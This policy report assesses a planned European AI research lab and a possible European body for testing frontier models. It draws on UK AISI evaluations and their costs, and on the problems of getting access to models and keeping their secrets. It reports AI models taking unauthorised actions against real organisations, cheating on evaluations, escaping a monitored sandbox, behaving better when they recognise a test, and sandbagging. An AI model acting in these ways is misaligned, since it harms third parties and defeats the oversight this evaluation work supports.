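Telecompaper describes EFAI as a laboratory for frontier models, Le Fil IA describes it as a laboratory for new AI architectures, and Hürriyet Daily News describes it as a venture to foster start-ups. EFAI's computing budget makes Le Fil IA's description the most plausible for its early years.

Le Fil IA gives the example of models of the physical world, usually called world models. A chatbot's underlying model learns mainly to predict the next piece of text, while a world model learns, often from video, to predict what will happen next in a place and how an action would change it. A robot with a good world model could simulate several ways of picking up a glass and rule out those in which the glass falls before it moves. Bertuzzi's February list also included "physical AI" (which covers robots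 and other machines), AI agents that carry out tasks on their own, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

World models suit Europe fairly well because its manufacturers have factories, machines and data that few AI companies can match. But Europe would have competitors. Google DeepMind already builds world models, and Yann LeCun left Meta to found a company devoted to them.

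Under the Berlin plan, the laboratory would do research that companies find too risky, then hand promising projects to start-ups once private investors were willing to fund them. This is a good way to get inventions out of a laboratory with a small budget, but any large and potentially dangerous model would probably belong to a new company, which might not have to follow EFAI's rules. EFAI could make safety conditions part of the licence when a company leaves, which would be easier to do before the first company wants to leave.

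### What the founders have promised on safety

The Berlin plan aimed for AI that was more capable, more reliable and "more aligned with our values". Summaries of the December launch emphasise open research and independence from American and Chinese suppliers. Neither they nor Bertuzzi's account of the research priorities mentions safety research, testing or protection against theft. The laboratory's statutes could still include all three, but there is no sign so far that anyone intends EFAI to examine other developers' models.

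The Centre for Future Generations welcomed the Berlin plan and argued that a non-profit would be under less pressure than AI companies to "release or perish". As conditions of its support, it said the laboratory should concentrate on AI that people can understand and control, protect its research from spies, choose a leader with both technical and political skill, and avoid making every decision by consensus. The Centre cited Matt Clifford's founding leadership of what is now the UK AISI as a partial model for the leader's job.

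One of these conditions fits badly with the laboratory the seven countries have announced. The Centre saw the new body as the right place for sensitive work that might have military uses, whereas EFAI will be an "open" laboratory. Openness lets outsiders check EFAI's results and gives thieves less reason to break in. But openness would be a serious mistake if an agent trained there turned out to be very good at attacking computer networks. EFAI will need a rule for withholding such a model, applied by someone other than the model's developers.

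If EFAI released a general-purpose model above the 10^25 threshold, the AI Act would normally require it to test the model for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties would apply even if the model were free to download, and the exemption for pure research would end once the model was publicly released. EFAI would then need at least a small testing team for its own models. The AI Office would supervise EFAI, but it belongs to the Commission, which helped to launch the laboratory, so other governments might reasonably wonder how strict it would be. Using an outside examiner, such as the UK AISI, would be an inexpensive way to reassure them.

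EFAI's choice of research could also help safety. One of the neglected methods in the Centre's plan is to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within set limits. Such a proof needs a model of the world in which the system acts, and EFAI's researchers might build better ones. But better world models would also make agents more capable, and this could happen before the proofs are available.

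If EFAI invented a successful new kind of AI, many of today's safety tests would fit it poorly, because most of them question a chatbot or give an agent tasks on a computer. Somebody would have to develop new tests, and EFAI's staff would know the systems best. This is perhaps the most promising way for EFAI to give Europe safety expertise that other countries lack, but it depends on a scientific breakthrough that may never happen.

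### Quicker than CERN, and easier to leave

EFAI would meet few of the conditions that Hoos and Irgens set for a real CERN for AI. Seven governments started it without waiting for a treaty. The Commission is a partner, private donors supply most of the announced money, and their commitments last five years instead of decades. Unlike CERN, EFAI has announced no scale of contributions based on national income.

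This does make EFAI much faster to set up. If it opens on time, it will have taken about a year and a half from the Berlin summit, roughly a third of the time CERN's treaty took. Scaled contributions are also less necessary when countries mainly lend computers they already own.

This arrangement makes the lab less stable. A country that lends computing time could redirect it after an election, or when its own companies complain of a shortage, without having to persuade the other members as it would at CERN. Without a council in which each country has one vote, the largest donors and the owners of the biggest supercomputers may end up setting the research agenda. The Centre suggests teams of mixed nationality and affiliation, so that resources go to the best project rather than back to whoever supplied them. This would help only if the director could move chips and money between projects without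 asking every contributor.

The essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicted that politicians would choose a laboratory that tries to catch up with the leading companies. EFAI partly confirms this. At the Paris summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said of the competition with America and China that "we can win this race" (Hürriyet Daily News). EFAI can't win that race with its current budget, so its founders will have to find more money or settle for research the leaders have neglected. Doing the neglected research would be better for safety and probably a better use of €1 billion.

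All seven founders are EU members. The Berlin plan was open to partners from outside the EU, and the Centre suggested Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, the same three as in its own blueprint. Adding them should be easier for EFAI than for a treaty organisation, and the United Kingdom would bring the most experience of testing frontier models.

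## How frontier models are tested, and what a testing body costs

In February 2024, three months after it opened, the UK AISI announced that it had begun testing AI models before release. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI is therefore the best guide to what a European testing body would have to do and spend.

### One test from start to finish

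In April 2026 AISI tested how well Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from Anthropic, could attack computer networks, and described the work in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The testers first had to turn a general worry, that criminals might find a model useful, into something they could measure, such as how often the model takes over a small company's network after getting inside.

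Since 2023 the institute's tests have moved from questioning chatbots to "capture-the-flag" challenges and then to simulated attacks on whole networks. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The challenges have four levels of difficulty, and the highest is meant for experts.

Each challenge tests one skill, but a real attack combines many. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. The steps include stealing passwords, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar software works (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). The testers also score partial progress, so they can distinguish a model that fails at the start from one that nearly finishes.

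Next, they try to bring out everything the model can do, which they call elicitation. A weak set-up can make a dangerous model look harmless. The institute explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it network access. In an earlier evaluation on the same simulation, models also had Kali Linux, a standard set of hacking tools, and software that let them try something, see the result and try again. Each of Mythos Preview's runs could use up to 100 million tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes). Its results were still improving as it approached this limit, so its score is best treated as a minimum.

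The institute compares models with human experts by how long tasks take people. It estimates that a person would need 20 hours for The Last Ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed experts on more than a third of its shorter tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. From these times, it can calculate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would complete 80% of tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

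In February 2026 the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or less than threefold growth in a year.

A model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the testers repeat each task. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, which it did in three of its ten attempts, and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

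With only ten attempts, three successes are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, but two equally good versions could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Better evidence of improvement is that the later version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulation that no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts.

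The institute estimates the uncertainty in its time horizons by recalculating each one 1,000 times with random samples of its tasks and runs. Its figures for the best models are the least certain, because only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

The testers concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. They could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended networks, because their simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They also cautioned that the model's early failure on Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems, was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in an ordinary IT section.

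The institute tests safeguards differently, by trying to break them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. A successful attack proves that the safeguard is weak, but a failed one is harder to interpret because someone with more time or a better algorithm might still get through.

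### Why good tests are becoming more expensive

The institute's older tests are becoming too easy for new models. It limits its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens per task, partly so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. It is now building harder simulations with active defenders, though these will presumably become too easy as well.

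A low token limit also hides what a model can do. In July 2026 the institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, ten full-length runs of The Last Ones would cost $10,000. That is cheap for one simulation, but giving 20 models ten runs each at 100 simulations of this size would cost $20 million.

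Testers also have to check how a model got its score. In July the UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer by exploiting a mistake in the test hasn't shown the skill the testers wanted to measure, so someone has to examine the record of each run. These records can be enormous, and the institute has built software to help.

The most serious problem is keeping the model inside the test. In one of the institute's capture-the-flag challenges, the testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, access to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. It also attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people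 will install.

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume, about eight weeks after it disclosed the incident. A new European body would need such protections from the start, and it might not have a national cybersecurity agency to help it.

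It is also getting harder for testers to see how models reach their answers. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and testers read it to find out why a model did something. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

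*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. In another experiment, the institute asked models to break out of a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

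### What a clean result is worth

Models increasingly reason about whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on its own tests of unreleased models. In one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, 凤凰网科技 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

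A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would in real use, so the 96% doesn't show that the test results were false. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise a test, from "evaluation invariance", behaving the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

Anthropic's own audits suggest that awareness of being tested affects how Mythos 5.2 behaves. Using tools that examine a model's internal workings, Anthropic found signs in 43% of the audit transcripts that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

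A small experiment suggests how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting, illegitimate shortcut. Some prompts began with an extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and compared the models on one rather artificial task, so the difference between them matters more than the exact numbers.

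A simple calculation shows what this does to a clean result. Suppose that testers think there is a 20% chance that a new model cheats when it can get away with it. Suppose also that honest models always pass their test and that it catches 90% of cheating models. If the model passes, the chance that it is a cheat falls to about 2%:

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.02.

Now suppose that most cheating models recognise the test and behave themselves, so that it catches only 20% of them. A pass then lowers the chance only to about 17%:

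(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8) ≈ 0.17.

The model has passed the same test with the same score, but the testers have learned almost nothing.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the institute's security incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing is real. This seems right, because a model that too readily believes it is in a simulation can do real damage.

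Tests of ability have a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. A model can't complete a 32-step attack by pretending, so a high score is convincing as long as the testers rule out cheating. A low score could mean that the model is weak, that the testers set it up badly or that it held back.

More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. In April 2026 the UK AISI reported putting an AI agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of the human operators. Testers could also copy peralice's method by running each behavioural test with and without a statement that it is a test, and publishing the difference. If the two results were far apart, readers would know not to trust the better one.

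### What the UK AISI costs

The institute says it gets £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff (AISI, as of June 2026). It calls itself the world's largest government team researching AI safety and security. Its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team.

The British institute's annual budget of £66 million is about €76 million, assuming €1.15 to the pound. That is 0.6–0.8% of the €10–12 billion a year that the laboratory proposed by the Centre for Future Generations would cost, and a little under half of the €160 million a year that EFAI's private partners have promised.

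In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which does not specify the number of years. Spread over four years, the money would raise the yearly budget to £96 million, about 1% of what the Centre's laboratory would cost. Even if the institute spent it all in one year, the share would be about 2%.

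These figures leave out some of the cost. The institute has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers. A European body without similar access would have to buy computing time. The institute also benefits from early access to developers' models and from the expertise of the security services. Its interim director was formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ.

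But a newcomer wouldn't have to start from nothing. Inspect, the institute's software for running tests, has been free since April 2024, and the institute has also published parts of the engineering behind its evaluations. A European team could use these within weeks and spend its money on new tests. It would still need time to recruit, since the institute had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and took up to two more years to pass 100.

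Even if a European body hired 100 technical staff at an average cost of €200,000 each, it would spend only €20 million a year on them, about a quarter of the British institute's budget. Europe can clearly afford that, but the law may not allow public bodies to pay staff that much.

### Do testers need to train large models themselves?

Supporters of a single large laboratory can argue that only people who build frontier models really understand them. If that were true, testing would cost far more than €76 million a year. The table shows the estimated cost today of the computing needed to train three well-known models, assuming each H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs €2 an hour.

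| Training run of this size | GPU-hours | Computing cost | Share of the UK AISI's yearly budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 210,000 | €0.4 million | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 14 million | €28 million | 37% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 350 million | €690 million | about 900% |

Salaries, data and failed experiments would add to these costs. A testing body could easily afford to train models on the scale of GPT-3, but a single training run on the scale of Grok 4's would use up nine years of its budget.

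Testers have three good reasons to train some models themselves. One is that training largely determines how a model behaves. If developers reward a model for passing automatic checks, it may learn to fool the checks, and a researcher who has seen this happen will know where to look for it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) adds that risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building their systems. A team that only knows how to examine finished products might miss them.

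Testers also need flawed models to check their own methods. If a test for deception finds nothing, either the model is honest or the test doesn't work. Researchers can check the test by running it on a model they have trained to deceive. The UK AISI has similarly used an "auditing game" to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms. In a game like this, one team prepares some models that sandbag and another tries to identify them.

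The last reason is recruitment. Many of the best researchers want to build things and to have plenty of chips for experiments, so a body that only tests other people's models may bore them.

The British institute has managed without a frontier model of its own, but it has hired people from AI companies who know how such models are built. The EU would find this harder because it has few companies that train very large models. A research laboratory such as EFAI could help by giving scientists experience of building them before some move into testing.

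How much model training testers need to do depends on the test. To find out whether a model can attack a network or whether its safeguards will hold, they need access to the model, good tasks and skilled attackers, but they don't need to train any models themselves.

An attacker might remove some safeguards by training the model further. In October 2026 the institute published a study of protein models whose developers had removed dangerous data before training. This worked well at first, but the protection did not necessarily survive further training. To test for this, researchers must be able to retrain a model, though it can be a fairly small one.

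The best case for a serious training programme comes from tests for deception and sandbagging. Researchers can try out these tests on open models with planted flaws or on modest models trained from scratch. But a small model with a planted flaw may be much easier to catch than a frontier model that has learned to deceive on its own, so a test that works on the first could fail on the second. The obvious remedy is to ask a frontier developer to prepare flawed versions of its own model. This would cost far less than training a new one, but it would depend on the developer's cooperation.

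To judge how a model was developed, testers need its training records and conversations with the engineers who built it. They would learn useful general lessons from building a different model in Europe, but not which rewards Anthropic or OpenAI had used in training.

A European testing body should therefore have a small training team and a reliable supply of computing power, but it does not need a frontier model. Ten GPT-3-sized training runs a year would cost about €4 million, and most experiments could be much smaller.

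### Germany's new institute and the problem of pay

Germany is already trying to copy the British institute. On 8 June 2026 its National Security Council decided to establish an AI safety and security institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). According to CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, the release of Claude Mythos had made the question more urgent because the UK AISI was the only government body involved outside the United States.

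The government started by borrowing from two existing agencies, with the Federal Office for Information Security covering security and the Federal Network Agency covering safety. By early August this small "nucleus" was at work and talking to its British and French counterparts. That took only two months, but the arrangement postpones the difficult decisions about how to hire specialists.

The first problem is pay. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, says the institute needs technical experts with international reputations who can deal with OpenAI and Anthropic as equals. According to The Decoder, it wants to pay them outside the usual public salary scales. That would require changing the law, because Germany generally forbids organisations funded mainly by federal grants from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees earn.

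Bitkom (2026) proposes a limited company (GmbH) owned by the federal government, which the cabinet could set up at short notice. Pralle and colleagues also highlight this option. A company can hire people faster and on more flexible terms than a ministry, but changing the legal form doesn't by itself remove the limit on pay. Bitkom therefore wants a law specifically exempting the institute from that limit. Bitkom's members have an obvious interest in the kind of institute Germany creates, and Bitkom would like one without regulatory powers, but its point about salaries is still valid.

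A European body should settle both questions before it starts hiring. EuroHPC chose restrictive hiring rules that the law didn't require, so the new body's founders would have to write competitive pay into its statutes.

Location has been contentious even within one country. Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken have competed to host Germany's AI safety institute, according to Tech Policy Press. Munich has technology companies, Berlin has the ministries, Darmstadt has cybersecurity engineers and Saarbrücken has a well-known group of AI researchers. The institute has opened in Berlin, as invest-in.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) reported on 1 September. Pralle and colleagues still list its long-term location as an open question.

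The best site is probably wherever enough experienced researchers are willing to live. Testers need secure offices more than a location near a ministry, and they can travel to brief officials. In May 2024 the British institute announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it tests and to many of the people it might hire. A European body could do the same, and a second office would be much cheaper than moving the whole organisation to please another member state.

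Germany hasn't fully settled what the institute will test either. The council's decision seems to be mainly about cybersecurity, but the government has since promised a broader institute. Outside proposals would include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and the loss of human control over AI. The choice affects hiring, since someone who can break into a company's network may know nothing about biological viruses or deception in language models.

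Any European body would compete with the German and British institutes for many of the same people. Kevin Baum, one of the researchers behind an earlier plan for a German institute, warns against simply building another centre and adding to the fragmentation. Seconding some of the German testers to a joint European team might be easier than recruiting another 100, provided Berlin lets them keep their salaries.

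## Getting access to frontier models and keeping their secrets

Even with excellent testers, a European facility could have little to test, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, raised this problem in an essay about a CERN-like organisation for AI safety. Such an organisation probably wouldn't own the most capable models, so it would need "privileged, structured access" to them, in the essay's words. Structured access lets outsiders study a model in depth under agreed limits, without the developer handing it over.

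Different tests require different levels of access. A model's answers alone can show whether it can break into a network, but signs that it has recognised it is being tested may be visible only in its internal workings, and only training records show what the developer rewarded. Chatham House thinks a safety organisation would also need each model's training data and other material on its design and operation.

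There are four ways to get a model:

| Route | What testers can see | When | Who can refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary agreement | Whatever the developer allows, sometimes only answers | Before release | The developer or its government |
| AI Office evaluation | Potentially everything the developer's staff can see | After release in the EU, and possibly before | The developer, at the risk of a fine |
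| Downloadable model | Answers and internal workings, but rarely training records | After release | Nobody, once the file is public |
| The facility's own model | Everything | From the start of training | Only the facility's own board |

### Voluntary agreements

The UK AISI relies on voluntary agreements. Their great advantage is that developers can learn of weak safeguards before release, in time to fix them or postpone the launch. But the institute has no legal right to access models, and it had problems twice in September 2026.

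On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the institute, and didn't explain why. Comparable American organisations did get access. According to the Financial Times, as cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the British testers before launch.

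Three weeks later, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). By 11 October the White House had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and the institute later tested Mythos 5.2 before its release.

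Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute that depends on companies' voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. He is right that this is a weakness, but British testers have seen far more unreleased models than any EU body. A European facility should seek similar agreements, preferably backed by law.

### Five months without Mythos

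Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said it could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company gave the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The UK AISI published its test results for the model the same month. Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, only Germany's agency confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it hadn't been able to test the model.

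The Commission tried for weeks without success to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Meanwhile, OpenAI was sharing its own cybersecurity model with the AI Office. In May, thirty members of the European Parliament called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access to Mythos. At the end of that month, Anthropic offered to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

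The two sides then had to agree on terms. ENISA needed a secure way to use the model, a source told Agence Europe (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). The two sides also negotiated how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems while European staff used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

In June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 (the next version) and Fable 5 (a more restricted form of the same model). Anthropic had to switch both off worldwide, and even its own employees outside the United States couldn't use them, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The restrictions ended on 30 June. The next day the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's offer had still not led to access, as MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*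 (2026) reports.

ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic had released it to selected partners. By then Mythos 5.1 was out, but ENISA didn't have it. Anthropic also allowed only defensive use, which may rule out some of the attack simulations that British testers run. Neither side said which configuration ENISA had received. This matters, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, because different versions can give different results.

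By September the EU had examined one Mythos model after its release and apparently none before release. The British institute had tested Mythos Preview in April, a newer version of it in May and Mythos 5 by July. From April to September, the EU had to rely on Anthropic's and Britain's accounts of a model that could take over a small company's network. The institute estimates that the length of cyber tasks the best models can complete doubles in slightly less than those five months.

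Some of the delay was probably Europe's fault. Anthropic made its offer before Washington's ban, so an agency with a secure testing room and agreed terms might have started testing in June. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached ENISA within about a week of its release on 3 September. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre plan to have a secure testing platform ready by the end of 2026.

### The AI Office's right to demand a model

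Since 2 August 2026 the EU has also had a legal route to access. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if documents alone don't show whether its developer is obeying the law. It can also investigate a model that may pose serious risks across the EU. It must consult a board of member states before doing either. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm CMS in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*.

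Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that run it, even if this goes beyond the access the developer's own employees have. It should also get training records if they are necessary for the evaluation. The Commission can make the developer switch off any logging that would track the tests, because the developer could otherwise see the questions and train its next model to answer them well.

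The timing is much less favourable, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. In April, CMS thought Anthropic could probably use this exemption for Mythos. It was also unsure whether the Act covered a model that was unavailable in the EU but that someone elsewhere used to attack European systems.

Developers have to assess serious risks before they release a model in the EU, and those that have signed the EU's code of practice must finish the assessment two weeks beforehand. Those two weeks would be a good time for outside testing, but the Act leaves the assessment to the developer. In an emergency, the Commission can block a release while it investigates, if it has preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the law. Without access to the model, it would have to get that evidence from documents or somebody else's tests.

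The first dispute over these limits began in October, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during the companies' own tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Lawyers argue that the exemption puts such tests beyond the AI Office's reach. Hacking a real company clearly affects the world outside the laboratory, but the developer can reply that the model was still in development.

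If the developers win this argument, the AI Office will be able to inspect a dangerous model only after its launch. The EU could prevent this by extending Article 92 to any very large model that a developer plans to release in Europe within a month.

### Could a European facility test for the AI Office?

The AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, so it will need help. Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. A European facility could probably qualify, because the rules refer to an expert's ownership, management and personnel, which makes sense only if organisations can apply.

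The Commission can choose experts through an open call, which may produce a standing list, or through ordinary public procurement. It can also appoint experts directly from its scientific panel, whose 60 members include Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage. Members serve as individuals, so the facility couldn't join the panel, though some of its staff might. There may soon be a more permanent role too, because in July the Commission promised a call to create an EU evaluation capacity that would start work in 2027 (*Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

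To decide whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider any ownership, managers, staff or resources the expert shares with an AI developer, and any contracts between the expert and developers over at least the previous 12 months. This would make it hard to appoint the laboratory proposed by the Centre for Future Generations, because it would sell its own models. EFAI would have the same problem once it released a model. A testing unit inside either laboratory would share that laboratory's managers and chips, which is another reason to make the unit a separate organisation. Accepting donations from AI companies would also be a mistake, even from companies whose models the facility didn't test.

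Voluntary agreements are contracts too, so a facility that examined Anthropic's models before release under such an agreement could weaken its claim to examine them later for the AI Office. These contracts don't automatically disqualify anyone, because the Commission only has to take them into account. The facility should accept no payment from developers, limit each agreement to access and confidentiality, and publish the terms.

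When the Commission assesses independence, it also considers any earlier appointments it has made. This is a sensible precaution against experts who depend on the Commission for work, but it suits occasional consultants better than a permanent institute. A facility with its own long-term budget could at least show that it didn't depend on being appointed again.

### Models that need no permission

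Anyone with enough chips can study a downloadable model. Testers can trace its internal workings, retrain it and try to remove its safeguards without the developer watching. Most developers publish little about their training data, though, so its origins may remain unclear. DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so downloading them is the easiest way to examine Chinese AI.

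Criminals can download a published model on the same day as everyone else. Discovering that the model is dangerous can help people defend themselves, but nobody can recall it. CEPS (2026) notes that the EU's rules already apply to powerful downloadable models from abroad, and that a foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU. This made little difference for DeepSeek, because people could keep copying the weights whatever the representative did.

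These models are still useful as a warning. In April, CMS mentioned fears that downloadable models could match Mythos within six months. A facility that had already tested Mythos would know which tests to run first on such a model. It could also publish these tests freely, so other researchers could check its work.

The facility can see everything about a model it trains itself, including the training records that companies rarely share. Its board could still refuse an experiment that was too dangerous or too expensive. These models help to check tests but can't replace the companies' models. The facility should use them only for research, because releasing them would make it a developer and endanger its independence under the AI Act.

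### What a testing laboratory must keep secret

A testing laboratory couldn't follow CERN's rule of publishing its results, because it would know how companies build their models and what their next products can do. Some of its own findings would also be dangerous to publish. If its staff found a way to make a chatbot explain how to produce a weapon, a terrorist could use the same method until the developer fixed the model.

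Companies also worry about theft. Chatham House reports concerns that thorough testing may require a copy of the model, and that sharing one could damage the developer's business or spread the model before anyone has tested it properly. The simplest protection is to keep the model on the developer's computers. Testers can connect to it from a secure room, and the developer can run the testers' tools for examining its internal workings. A break-in at the testing facility could then expose test results but not the model's weights.

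Some tests would still need a copy of the model's weights, for example if the developer might interfere. The facility could keep the copy on machines with no internet connection and delete it afterwards. But a facility storing frontier weights would attract the same foreign intelligence services as the developer's own data centre, and would need protection near the top of the RAND security scale that the Centre for Future Generations uses.

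Protecting developers' secrets requires as much attention to employees as to computers. Testers should pass background checks, own no shares in AI companies and wait some time after leaving before joining one. The Commission already has a milder rule for outside lawyers and technical experts who see confidential files on a developer's behalf. The Commission must be told if they take a job with that developer or one of its competitors within three years of the end of the investigation. The facility could apply at least this rule to its staff.

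The building needs rooms where visitors and phones aren't allowed. The network must block hackers and, as the British institute learned, prevent models from getting out. Each company's material should have its own storage and passwords, so that someone testing OpenAI's models can't read Anthropic's files.

### An open section and a closed one

Only part of the facility would need to be secret. An open section could host visiting scientists, develop tests on downloadable models and publish nearly all its work. A much smaller closed section, with permanent staff, would examine companies' unreleased models. The open section could share its methods freely with the closed one, but anything going the other way would need a review.

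The facility could publish results from the closed section in stages. It could release its overall judgement when the developer releases the model. It could describe a method of attack once the developer has repaired the weakness, or after a set period such as 90 days, as is common in software security. It would keep the exact test questions secret for as long as it wanted to use them. Developers could check a draft for trade secrets, but they shouldn't be able to change its conclusions.

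Secrecy would still weaken the science, because most outsiders couldn't repeat the closed tests. If the developer agreed, the facility could ask the British or German institute to repeat some of them. Staff would also publish less than their university colleagues. Some good researchers will dislike that, so the facility should let people divide their time between the two sections.

### Would companies and Washington trust it?

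More member governments mean more people who might leak or steal a secret. The US government has hesitated to share new models even with Britain, one of its closest intelligence partners. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, expects more such hesitation because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A facility with 20 or more member states may seem to have no chance of getting access to these models.

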